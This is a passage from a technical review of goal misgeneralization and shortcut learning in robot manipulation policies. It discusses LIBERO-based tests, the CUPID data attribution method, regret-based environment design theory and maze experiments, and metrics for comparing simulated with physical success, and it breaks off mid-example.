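The experimenters deliberately introduced the correlation that led to the shortcut on the physical arm, but similar unintended correlations also occur in standard training data. In much of LIBERO, each arrangement of objects appears with only one task, so a policy can tell what to do from the image alone.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found that rewording the instructions lowered success less than most other changes did. But when they deleted the instructions altogether, one strong policy, OpenVLA-OFT, still did about as well on a set of tasks that involve putting a named object in a basket, so the smaller drop from rewording need not reflect a good grasp of language.

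When the instruction was changed to name a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and recordings show the arm doing the task it had learned for that scene. It put the alphabet soup in the basket when told to put in the butter. In another scene, it took the butter when told to take the tomato sauce. It also took chocolate pudding instead of salad dressing, and cream cheese instead of milk.

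These simulated cases do well on all three tests. The arm picked up an object and delivered it to the basket, the object was identifiable, and the demonstrations were correct. No experimenter had paired soup with the scene to produce a failure.

Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, tested this more systematically with π0.5, a successor to π0. They changed only the task in each LIBERO scene, after checking that the new task was physically possible. Success fell from 93.8% on 40 original tasks to 21.4% on 59 new ones.

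| What the new instruction changed | New tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
| Place to put it | 13 | 0% |
| Which of two similar objects to pick up | 5 | 11.0% |
| Opening a drawer instead of moving an object | 3 | 31.7% |

The arm failed all 260 attempts with a new destination, and Hou and Zhao report that the policy never redirected to it. Clumsiness is an unlikely explanation because the object and the grasp were unchanged. However, a low success rate alone does not show what the arm did instead.

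The researchers also tried to fix the problem through training. With 56 demonstrations of a single new task, success on that task rose from about 4% to 90%, which they attribute to memorization. When they trained on one original task and five new ones, success on the new tasks reached 28%, but it was only 4% when they trained on the same five with all 40 original tasks. The original data, in which the picture reliably indicates the task, apparently outweighed the few examples in which the instruction mattered.

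### Reaching for the right object

Other simulated tests give a more favorable picture of VLAs. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separately recorded whether the gripper came close to the correct object, grasped it, and completed the task. A fine-tuned π0 came close to the correct object in 84.5% of trials, grasped it in 54.4% and completed the task in 30.4%. On this evidence, the policy usually identifies the correct object, and most failures are due to a lack of skill in handling it.

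However, the basic scenes in this benchmark contain only the object to move and the place to put it, so a policy that ignored the instruction could still reach for the right object. The measure is also lenient, because it counts a trial as correct if the gripper passes near the object at any point. When Fang and colleagues added confusing objects and described the target indirectly, for instance by placing an orange near a box of orange juice, the share of trials in which π0 reached the right object fell to 38.9%. The two kinds of failure coexist, and distinguishing them requires a scene with at least two plausible targets.

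### A background color that changed how a robot pulled a book

*CUPID* (2025), a paper on choosing training data, describes a case involving a physical robot arm that arose from an uneven mixture of demonstrations. The arm had to take a particular book off a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book was stacked on it. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both methods, but horizontal pulls occurred more often against a white background.

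With the white background in place, the policy often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and the book fell. It succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%).

To find the demonstrations responsible, they estimated how the policy's performance would change if a given demonstration counted for slightly more in training. For demonstration $k$, the estimate over $m$ trials is

$$\hat{\Psi}_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i\, A_{ik}$$

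where $R_i$ is the return in trial $i$ and $A_{ik}$ measures how strongly the demonstration encouraged the actions taken in that trial, averaged over its steps. A demonstration that mostly encouraged actions in failed trials gets a low value. The method picked out horizontal pulls against a white background. After the researchers removed the lowest-ranked demonstrations and trained again, success rose to 84%, a change that chance would rarely produce with 25 trials each.

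The robot stayed skilful and the demonstrations were correct, but the case is weak evidence that it pursued a different goal. The arm was still taking out the right book. The background led it to use the wrong method, and the falling book was a side effect. The case shows a physical robot using a shortcut, but not clearly pursuing a proxy goal.

Another task in *CUPID* shows that such a result is easy to misread. A robot could tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle by sliding it or by first lifting it into place, and two thirds of its demonstrations showed sliding. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution, which the robot could not see. Sliding no longer worked, but the policy still slid the bin and failed every time. This is a capability failure, because the policy had the right goal but used a method that no longer suited the bin.

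### Newer tests on physical robots

Robot policies still relied on shortcuts in tests from autumn 2026. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) used a physical two-armed robot that had to place a cup on the left or right target, as instructed. In training, a purple cup with a blue towel in the background always went left, and a green cup without the towel always went right. One VLA succeeded in every familiar trial. When the researchers swapped the pairings, it failed every trial, each time grasping the cup with the arm associated with the cup's color and background in training.

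This is the clearest physical case so far, but the researchers trained only one copy of the policy for each condition. They also counted a trial as a shortcut as soon as the wrong gripper closed to grasp the cup. The perfect score in familiar scenes suggests the arm could have gone on to place the cup on the wrong target.

The size of the effect depended on the cue and the policy. With cup color as the only cue, the same policy took the shortcut in 17.5% of swapped trials. A second policy, SmolVLA, which differs only in its pretrained vision-language model, took the shortcut in 27.5% of trials with both cues and in none with color alone.

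In simulation, Gerigk and colleagues paired two LIBERO tasks with different camera angles, then swapped the angles. In the swapped trials, π0 and π0.5 did the task associated with the camera angle instead of the instructed one 99% and 100% of the time. SmolVLA never took this shortcut, but it completed the instructed task in only 10% of swapped trials. The policy built on the vision-language model with the best general benchmark scores often took the shortcut, so a developer cannot assume that a more capable vision-language model will make a robot follow its instructions.

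The researchers also looked inside the policies. They took the internal values $h$ from which a policy computes its actions and compared them with the average values from two familiar situations, one with the same instruction ($c_{\text{task}}$) and one with the same visual cue ($c_{\text{cue}}$):

$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}} \rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert}$$

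A positive $m$ means the policy's internal state is closer to its state when doing the task associated with the cue. Across 21 combinations of policy and camera angle, $m$ closely tracked how often the policy took the shortcut. Blocking parts of the network from using the image showed that visual information pushed the early layers toward the cue in every policy examined. In the more robust policy, later layers used the instruction to correct this.

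*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned π0.5 for pick-and-place tasks on a physical robot and looked for ways to divert it. An object held near the robot's wrist camera drew the robot away from the instructed target in 68% of 50 trials. In another 50 trials, in which the gripper closed on nothing, the arm lifted anyway 82% of the time.

Of these two failures, only reaching for whatever fills the camera's view resembles a competent action directed at the wrong object. Lifting an empty gripper serves no goal; it is a habit the policy learned because a lift followed every grasp in the demonstrations.

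All these tests used models that other laboratories can download and fine-tune, usually with a small number of demonstrations. Gerigk and colleagues did not test π0.7, a 2026 successor to π0.5 with broader training data. The results show that shortcuts persist in widely used robot policies, but not how often the best current robots take them in ordinary use.

### Attempts to remove the shortcuts

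The simplest remedy is to record the missing combinations, as Xing and colleagues did with their third object. Recording more demonstrations of the usual kind does not necessarily help. Liu and colleagues explain that if the shortcut already predicts every decision in the demonstrations, the real evidence adds no information, however many similar demonstrations one collects.

They changed the data in three ways. They inserted distracting objects into the wrist camera's images without altering the correct action, wrote more detailed instructions, and added segments of random and failed movements labeled with what the robot actually did. Success on 50 test cases rose from 42% to 84%. Diversions by a nearby object fell from 68% to 20%, and lifts after an empty grasp fell from 82% to 24%. They caution that new labels cannot teach a robot to recover from an empty grasp if nobody has recorded a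 recovery.

Liu and colleagues also propose a score that a policy cannot raise by ignoring its inputs. They make some edits that should leave the action unchanged, such as adding an object out of the way, and others that should change it by a known amount, such as naming another object. If $R$ is how much the policy reacts to the irrelevant edits and $S$ is the fraction of the required change it makes after the relevant ones, both limited to the range from 0 to 1, the score is

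$$\frac{2S(1-R)}{S + (1-R)}$$

A policy that ignores instructions has a perfect $R$ of 0, but its $S$ is also 0, so it scores 0. The rewording test in *LIBERO-Plus* measured only something like $R$, so policies that ignored language seemed robust. The physical policy's score for instructions rose from 0.24 to 0.57 after the changes to its data.

Gerigk and colleagues instead change the training procedure, using a method they call *task scrubbing*. They train a small extra network to predict the task from the policy's processed image, and they train the image processing to make those predictions fail. This makes the visual cue an unstable guide to the task while the instruction remains stable, so the policy comes to rely on the instruction. With task scrubbing, the physical robot's policy, which had always followed the cup and towel, followed the instruction in every swapped trial.

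The method worked less reliably on π0.5. In the LIBERO test, it worked in two of three training runs, but the policy from the third still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. Average success on familiar pairings also fell from 66% to 45%. Gerigk and colleagues chose the method's strength partly by checking success on the swapped pairings. A developer who doesn't know which cue is misleading cannot do this, and the researchers say that tuning on familiar situations alone remains an open problem.

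*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network to recognize what stays the same in a recording when its viewpoint, background or image quality changes. The policy must then predict that unchanging content a few moments ahead and use the prediction to choose its actions. In a simulated test with swapped viewpoints, success rose from zero to 0.58 and the shortcut degree fell from 0.73 to 0.05. This method also depends on someone listing which visual changes count as irrelevant.

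### Memorized motions or goals?

A skeptic could accept all these results and still deny that any of the robots had a goal. On this account, a familiar scene triggers a familiar sequence of movements, so the arm that took the soup was not pursuing it.

The best evidence that embodied agents have pursued proxy goals comes from *LIBERO-PRO*, in which Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested existing policies on altered LIBERO tasks. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, the arm grasped the soup, even though the instruction was still to pick up the dressing. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the arm reached for the bottle's usual spot and closed its gripper on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movements as before.

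A policy with the goal of reaching the salad dressing would have searched for it. In further tests, Zhou and colleagues moved the target object and found that the arm tended to go to the old location. Fei and colleagues found that policies coped fairly well with extra objects on the table but much less well when the target had moved, and concluded that the policies had learned positions more than objects.

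Defenders of the goal description can reply that the policies were not replaying movements blindly. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the camera images with black frames, success fell almost to zero. This is weak evidence, since black frames might fail to trigger a memorized sequence. The displacement results in *LIBERO-PRO* are more useful. π0.5 still had some success when the object had moved by up to about 0.4 simulator units, whereas π0 and OpenVLA failed completely beyond about 0.2. π0.5 was correcting its movements by sight over a wider area than the other two.

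Kim and colleagues also reply that, with the viewpoints swapped, their unmodified policy never did the instructed task but frequently did the task paired with the viewpoint. They call this task substitution and distinguish it from difficulty acting from an unfamiliar angle. A policy confused by a new viewpoint would more often fail to complete any task.

Both sides are partly right, because the policy both selects a task and carries it out. The swapped-cue experiments show convincingly that an irrelevant cue can control which task the policy selects, even though the policy retains the skill. They provide little evidence about whether the selected behavior is goal-directed, because the objects stayed near their training positions, where a memorized motion and a pursued goal produce the same path. In the physical test by Xing and colleagues, the two bags moved only slightly between trials,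 so the arm may have pursued the tissue bag or merely the place where it usually lay.

Shah and colleagues define goals by behavior, so someone who doubts that agents have inner goals can still count some of these cases as goal misgeneralization if the agent performed the unintended task well. Langosco and colleagues' test, which compares a goal with a fixed rule, is stricter, and the simulated arm that closed on air would probably fail it.

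### The missing case

The table applies the three tests to the main robot and driving cases.

| Case | Setting | Learned from | Competent? | Identifiable other end? | Correct signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand that appeared to grasp (Christiano and colleagues) | Simulated | Human judgments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Car that did not restart (Codevilla and colleagues) | Simulated | Demonstrations | No | No | Yes |
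| Coke can instead of spoon (Xing and colleagues) | Simulated | Demonstrations | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Bag chosen by camera (Xing and colleagues) | Physical | Demonstrations | Mostly | Yes, a bag or its place | Yes |
| Soup instead of butter (Fei and colleagues) | Simulated | Demonstrations | Yes | Yes, soup or its place | Yes |
| Book pulled the wrong way (*CUPID*) | Physical | Demonstrations | Yes | No | Yes |
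| Arm chosen by cup and towel (Gerigk and colleagues) | Physical | Demonstrations | Probably | Yes, the other target | Yes |
| Lift after an empty grasp (Liu and colleagues) | Physical | Demonstrations | No | No | Yes |

None of these cases combines training in randomized simulation, a physical robot and a competently pursued wrong goal. The physical robots that took shortcuts had learned from demonstrations recorded on physical robots. The agents that learned proxy goals from a correct reward, such as Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, ran only in simulation. OpenAI's robot hand and its successors were trained in randomized simulation and then run on hardware, but their reported failures came from a lack of skill.

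The gap is only weak evidence that such failures don't occur. Most transfer experiments count successes in situations much like those in training, where a proxy goal would have no visible effect. Nobody appears to have looked for one by the following kind of experiment, which the kitchen arm can illustrate:

1. Train several policies in randomized simulation with a correct reward, keeping the tray at the left end of the counter. Use a different random seed for each policy, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change which object an agent prefers.
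2. Train a second group in the same way, with the tray in a new place each episode.
3. Run both groups on the physical arm with the tray on the left, to confirm that the skill has transferred.
4. Move the physical tray to the right. Record separately how often the mug ends up on the tray, at the left end of the counter, or somewhere else.
5. Repeat this with odd starting places, obstacles and pushes, to rule out a memorized movement.
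6. Run matched trials in the simulator.

If the first group kept delivering mugs to the left end despite the obstacles and pushes, this would be the missing case of goal misgeneralization. The second group would show that the arm can physically reach a tray on the right. The matched trials would show whether the wrong goal had transferred unchanged from simulation or had appeared only on the hardware. If the arm instead fumbled or froze when the tray moved, the result would be a capability failure. If it found the tray, training would have produced the intended goal even though the data did not favor it.

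An easier version could start from the simulated demonstrations that Li and colleagues' system generates. An experimenter would pair each task with one background in the demonstrations, then swap the backgrounds on the real table. This would test whether a policy learns a shortcut from simulated examples, but would not show what happens when a policy learns from reward. If the policy followed the background in 5% of swapped trials, 40 such trials would have an 87% chance of showing this error at least once.

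## Does wider randomization decide which goal is learned?

Suppose the company that trained the kitchen arm doubles its ranges for friction and motor delay and adds thousands of textures and lighting conditions, but leaves the tray at the left end of every simulated counter. The arm will probably drop fewer mugs, but nothing in the wider training discourages it from carrying them to the left end. More generally, a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states that an agent may learn the wrong goal if its training environment fits more than one.

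Randomization helps when it separates the intended goal from a proxy, but each kind of variation separates the goal from only some proxies. Varying the window's position across kitchens would penalize a policy that carries mugs to the brighter end of the counter, but not one that carries them to the left end. Some variation strengthens a shortcut, as it did when Xing and colleagues gave each task its own camera viewpoints.

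Adding variety can also make useful examples a smaller share of the training data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 simulated kitchens have the tray on the right. If the company adds 9,000 kitchens with unusual floors and lighting but always puts the tray on the left, the share with the tray on the right falls from 10% to 1%. Drawing the tray's position independently of everything else would keep that share at 10%. In maze experiments, a drop of this size changed which goal an agent learned.

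### Situations that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran those experiments and developed the theory behind them. Write $V_R(\pi, \xi)$ for the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in world $\xi$ under the intended goal $R$, and $V_{\tilde R}(\pi, \xi)$ for its expected return under a proxy goal $\tilde R$. A world is *non-distinguishing* if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V_{\tilde R}(\pi, \xi) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V_R(\pi, \xi)$$

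which means that every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. The regret of a policy in a world is

$$G_R(\pi, \xi) = \max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi', \xi) - V_R(\pi, \xi)$$

A world is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy has a regret greater than $C$ there.

Because of the words "at least one", the definition counts a maze as distinguishing even if training in it would not penalize every policy that pursues the proxy. For example, if walls block the way to a maze's corner, every route is equally useless for reaching it, so a policy that is best for the proxy "go to the corner" might find the cheese or might wander about.

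Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing worlds in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1.

### How average reward permits the wrong goal

No training run finds exactly the best policy, so the theory assumes only that training finds some policy within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best. The first theorem takes returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It states that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy with three properties:

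- its average return in training is within $\varepsilon$ of the best;
- it pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment;
- its average return in deployment, under the intended goal, falls short of the best by more than $\beta C$.

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. Its loss is zero in non-distinguishing worlds and at most 1 in each distinguishing world, so its average training loss is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance.

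For the kitchen arm, suppose 100 of 10,000 simulated kitchens have the tray on the right, and the company accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best average return. Both $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are then 0.01. In the homes where the arm will work, 90% of trays are on the right. The table compares three possible policies:

| Policy | Average return in training | Highest regret in any kitchen | Average return in homes |
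|---|---|---|---|
| Always delivers to the tray | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always delivers to the left end | 0.99 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Heads for the tray but drops 2% of mugs | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The company would accept the policy that delivers to the left end and reject the slightly clumsy one, although the clumsy one would be far more useful in people's homes.

The theorem shows only that training can end with the wrong goal. The policy that always delivers to the tray has a higher average, and training may well produce it. Which policy training produces depends on the learner's biases, which the theorem omits by design.

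### Training against the worst case

The second theorem concerns *minimax regret*, which judges a policy by the worlds where its regret is highest:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{\Lambda} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \Lambda}\left[ G_R(\pi, \xi) \right]$$

Here $\Lambda$ can be any probability distribution over the worlds that the simulator can produce. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum, its average return in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, whatever mixture of those worlds it meets there. The minimum is zero because the theorem assumes that a policy can see which world it is in and act optimally in each. The policy's worst-case regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$, and its regret in deployment cannot be higher, because the deployment mixture is one of the distributions in the maximum.

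By this standard, the arm that always delivers to the left end has a regret of 1 whether trays on the right occur in one kitchen in a hundred or one in a million. The clumsy arm, with a regret of 0.02, is much better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every mixture of worlds is within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret.

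Developers approximate this objective with *adversarial environment design*. A second algorithm, the adversary, selects training worlds where the policy's regret is high, while the policy learns to earn more reward in them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that if the process reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing alone, the policy minimizes worst-case regret. Domain randomization is the special case in which the adversary draws worlds at random.

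Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training agents in the worlds where the policy's return is lowest, but their adversaries mostly selected impossible mazes. In one set of experiments, the agent could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the selected mazes, whereas before selection this was true of 18% of the mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents never became competent in any kind of maze. Selecting mazes by regret avoids this problem because even the best policy earns nothing in an impossible maze, so every policy's regret there is zero.

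### Three maze experiments

The researchers tested both kinds of training in mazes 13 squares on a side, based on those of Langosco and colleagues.

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Typical training maze | Distinguishing maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
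| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

They varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from 0.001% to 10%, with further runs at 0% and 100%, and then tested the agents on distinguishing mazes. They compared three training methods:

- **Domain randomization** draws new mazes from the fixed mixture throughout training.
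- **Prioritized level replay** draws mazes from the same mixture and estimates the agent's regret in each. It stores about 4,000 of those with the highest regret and trains the agent on them.
- **ACCEL** also makes altered copies of the stored mazes and keeps the copies where regret is high. In the main experiments its edits could, for example, add a wall or move the agent's starting point, but they could not separate the cheese from the corner or the dish.

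With domain randomization, agents pursued the proxy goal until mazes that distinguish it from the intended goal made up about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. The agents remained skilful throughout, still navigating to the corner or the dish in mazes where they missed the cheese.

The regret-based methods generally coped with smaller shares of distinguishing mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them produced agents that went to the cheese when 1% of mazes were distinguishing. The most successful method was ACCEL with exact regret values, which the researchers calculated by solving each maze. It largely prevented goal misgeneralization in all three settings, even when only one maze in 100,000 was distinguishing. In all but one case, the regret-based methods selected distinguishing mazes much more often than those mazes occurred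 in the original mixture.

Longer training with domain randomization was only a partial substitute for regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization eventually produced the intended goal with 0.1% distinguishing mazes when training ran past the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as long per run because estimating regret requires extra attempts.

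The learner's biases also mattered. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's once, which made the dish easier to learn about. When the researchers showed each position once, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. In CoinRun, a share of 2% was enough. The thresholds of 1% and 10% are therefore specific to these mazes and networks, and a robot developer could not rely on them.

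The researchers also tested trained agents from Cheese in the Corner with the cheese in each of 122 positions in the same maze. Some agents that did well overall still failed when the cheese was in certain places.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate regret from experience. It estimated regret as the highest return the agent had ever earned in a maze minus the agent's current average return. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing mazes, so an agent seldom earns a high return in them by chance. The method then underestimates the best possible return, and therefore the regret.

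Suppose the best policy would earn nearly 3 in some maze, but the agent has never earned more than 1 there and now earns 1 on average. The maze's estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is nearly 2, so ACCEL would drop it in favor of less informative mazes.

The kitchen arm would be an even harder case. An arm that always delivers to the left end has probably never put a mug on a tray at the right end, since small random movements will not carry a mug a meter along the counter. Its best and current returns in such kitchens are both 0, so its estimated regret is also 0. The estimate would not distinguish kitchens that expose the wrong goal from impossible ones.

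*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because calculating it requires the best policy, so practical methods use substitutes. *TRACED* (2025) improves one such estimate by adding a term for errors in predicting what happens next. It tests the method on mazes and a simulated two-legged walker, but does not test which goals the policies learn.

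For some tasks, a robot developer may do better to compare the arm with a program that performs the same task. The ARSTAG system, for example, already writes programs that perform tabletop tasks in simulation. If such a program puts the mug on the right-hand tray and the arm never does, the arm's regret is at least as large as the difference in their returns. The program need not be the best possible policy, since any success where the arm fails is enough to flag the kitchen. This would not help with tasks that nobody can program, which are often the reason for using reinforcement learning.

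### Methods that favor success

Automatic domain randomization, which widens a parameter's range when the policy succeeds at its edge, has a different aim from minimax regret.

Suppose a developer lets the algorithm vary the tray's position, starting with a range of zero width at the left end. The algorithm first moves the tray a few centimeters. A tray is wider than a mug, so an arm that always puts the mug in the same spot still succeeds, and the algorithm widens the range. Once the tray moves far enough that the spot is beyond its edge, the arm's score drops and the algorithm stops widening the range or narrows it. The algorithm therefore tends to exclude the kitchens that would reveal the proxy goal.

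The arm might still learn the intended goal during training. Akkaya and colleagues also trained their policy on the attempts made at the edges of the ranges. Near the tray's edge, a small correction toward the tray would turn a miss into a success, and the arm would discover that correction much more easily than it would discover a tray a meter away. Gradual widening could then lead the arm to follow the tray. The outcome would depend on whether the arm learned the correction before the range narrowed. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted that nobody had studied OpenAI's approach in connection with goal misgeneralization.

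Some newer methods favor worlds that the policy sometimes solves. They rank each world by its *learnability*, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate there, so worlds solved half the time rank highest. This is a sensible way to teach a difficult skill, since a robot learns little from terrain it can't cross at all, but it would neglect worlds where a competent policy consistently does the wrong thing. For the arm that always goes left, $p$ is 0 in every kitchen with the tray on the right, so those kitchens score 0.

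### Environment design for robots since 2025

Researchers have recently tested regret-based methods on simulated robots, aiming to improve skill. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) compared 14 ways of choosing training terrain for five four-legged robots. Eight parameters defined each terrain, including slope, stair height and gap width. They ran each method five times on each robot and tested the policies on four sets of terrain, which gave 20 comparisons.

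| Method | How it chooses terrain | Comparisons in which it was in the leading group |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | At random from the full range | 0 of 20 |
| Prioritized level replay | Replays terrain with high estimated regret | 0 of 20 |
| ACCEL | Starts easy, then edits terrain with high estimated regret | 11 of 20 |
| Terrain curriculum | Harder after success, easier after failure | 13 of 20 |

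The best-performing method was a simple rule already common in legged robotics, and it does not use regret. Part of ACCEL's advantage may also come from starting on easy terrain. On one robot, the Unitree Go1, policies trained on random terrain from the full range of difficulty succeeded on 35% of moderately difficult test terrains, compared with 62% for policies trained only on easy random terrain and 54% for those trained with ACCEL.

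These results provide little evidence about which goal the policies learned. The policies received a commanded speed and direction, and none of the eight parameters changed what the robot was supposed to do. An episode counted as a success if the robot did not fall and ended far enough from its starting point, so a robot that walked in the wrong direction would have passed.

Other recent work is closer to physical robots but also focuses on skill. Li, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot to move at 2.5 meters a second over stairs, slopes and gravel by favoring tasks on which its performance was changing fastest. An arm that failed the same way every time would show no such change. *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain* (2026) matches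 terrain to the policy's growing ability and reports transfer to hardware.

*GACL* (2025) argues that open-ended searches for training worlds often drift toward tasks irrelevant to a robot's deployment. Its method, tested on wheeled and four-legged robots, keeps the training tasks close to those expected in use. Restricting the search to expected kitchens saves computing time, but if every expected kitchen has its tray on the left, the restriction also removes the worlds that would correct the arm's goal.

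### Do the assumptions hold for robots?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can reach the situations that expose the proxy goal, but not that anyone knows that goal in advance. In further experiments, they let ACCEL's edits move the cheese. ACCEL then found distinguishing mazes and used them in training even when the original mixture contained none. For the kitchen arm, a developer would not have to suspect that the left end of the counter was the proxy goal, but someone would still have to make the tray movable in the simulator.

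That requirement is easy to meet for trays, windows and stoves, since simulators can usually reposition objects. It is harder to meet for a toddler who wants to share the owner's blueberries, or for any feature nobody thought to model. When a simulator cannot separate two goals, developers might try to predict which one training will favor. Brown and Young did this for their maze agents by modeling how an agent's attraction to each color and shape changes during training. A version fitted only to agents trained on one object also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two in succession. But fitting it required many trained agents, all in one kind of maze, and nobody knows whether such a model could work for a robot.

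The theorems also assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing situations. If the tray never moves in the original kitchens, a developer might define success as a mug standing within 10 centimeters of a fixed point, which gives the right reward in all of them. Once the adversary moves the tray, the same code rewards the arm for leaving the mug on the bare counter. The arm's measured regret is then zero, and training reinforces the wrong behavior. An adversary could also favor worlds where a fault in the simulated physics makes a very high reward possible, because a policy that does not exploit the fault has high measured regret. Developers would need to inspect the worlds the adversary selects.

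A third difficulty is that the basic guarantee assumes the policy can identify which world it is in, but robots cannot observe everything that matters. Suppose the arm cannot distinguish fragile glasses from sturdy ones, and even the best compromise in grip force leaves a regret of 0.3 in the worst kitchens. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee then weakens by up to 0.3. The arm could misplace nearly a third of mugs in kitchens with the tray on the right without raising its worst-case regret.

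In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) found that training can stall for this reason. The adversary keeps choosing worlds where regret can't be reduced further, while the policy could still improve in others. They propose a refined objective that continues training in those other worlds. A robot hand or a walking robot would probably need something similar, since it can't fully observe friction and load.

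Regret also treats missed benefits and harm alike. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that comparing a system with the best possible outcome cannot show whether it does damage, and proposes comparing it with what would happen if nobody deployed it. Suppose a kitchen without the arm scores 0. In one kitchen the best policy earns 10 and the arm earns 5, for a regret of 5. In another the best policy earns 1 and the arm earns −3 by setting a plastic cup on a burner, for a regret of 4. An adversary that selects kitchens only by regret would train the arm in the first, where it is already useful. Ideal training would eventually make regret small in both kitchens, but the choice matters if the developer has to stop earlier.

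The maze results are a counterexample, so they show that widening ordinary randomization does not always prevent goal misgeneralization. They are weaker evidence that regret-based training would prevent it in robots, because the successful maze agents could see the whole maze and the best results required exact solutions, which developers of a robot arm would not have.

### An experiment on a physical arm

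To find out how far the maze results carry over, an experimenter could extend the physical test of the kitchen arm, in which the tray moves to the right end after training. It would need five groups of policies, all trained for the same number of steps:

| Range of physics and appearance | Kitchens with the tray away from the left end | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | None | Domain randomization |
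| Wide | None | Domain randomization |
| Wide | 1% | Domain randomization |
| Wide | 10% | Domain randomization |
| Wide | 1% | Regret-based, with a scripted program to estimate the best return |

Each group would contain at least five policies with different random seeds.

If wide physics alone decided the goal, the second group would find the tray more often than the first. Under the theory, both would go left, but the second would drop fewer mugs. The most informative comparison is between the two 1% groups. If all five regret-based policies delivered to the tray and all five of the others went left, chance would produce that split once in 252 times. If both groups found the tray, the thresholds from the mazes would be too pessimistic for this arm, and ordinary randomization with an occasional moved tray would be enough.

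A second round could test proxies that the trainers do not know about. A separate team would choose one adjustable feature, such as the position of the stove, and pair it with the tray in all but 1% of the starting kitchens. The trainers would run the regret-based method without knowing which feature was chosen, and the other team would then break the pairing in the physical kitchen.

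## Do simulated scores predict physical ones?

Suppose a new version of the kitchen arm succeeds in 90% of simulated kitchens and the old version in 70%. A developer might conclude that the new version is better, that it will succeed in about 90% of physical kitchens, or that it will fail on the robot in the same situations and in the same way as in the simulator. People often treat evidence for one of these conclusions as evidence for the others. To choose between the two versions, the developer only needs a correct ranking, but to tell a customer how often the arm will fail, the developer needs an accurate success rate. To find out in simulation that the arm carries mugs to the left end when the tray moves, the developer needs a simulator that reproduces that failure.

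### Two measures of agreement

Most studies report a correlation between the average scores of several policies. If policy $i$ has physical score $x_i$ and simulated score $y_i$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over all $N$ policies, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i}(x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i}(y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation between simulated and physical scores is 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line, whatever the line's slope or height, and 0 when there is no linear relation.

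The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures the cost of ranking errors. For each policy, one finds the other policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, takes the largest physical gap among them, and averages these gaps over all policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\;|x_i - x_j|\cdot\mathbb{1}\big[(y_i < y_j) \neq (x_i < x_j)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the two orders disagree and 0 if they agree.

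Take three versions of the kitchen arm:

| Version | Simulated success | Physical success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% |
| B | 90% | 60% |
| C | 80% | 70% |

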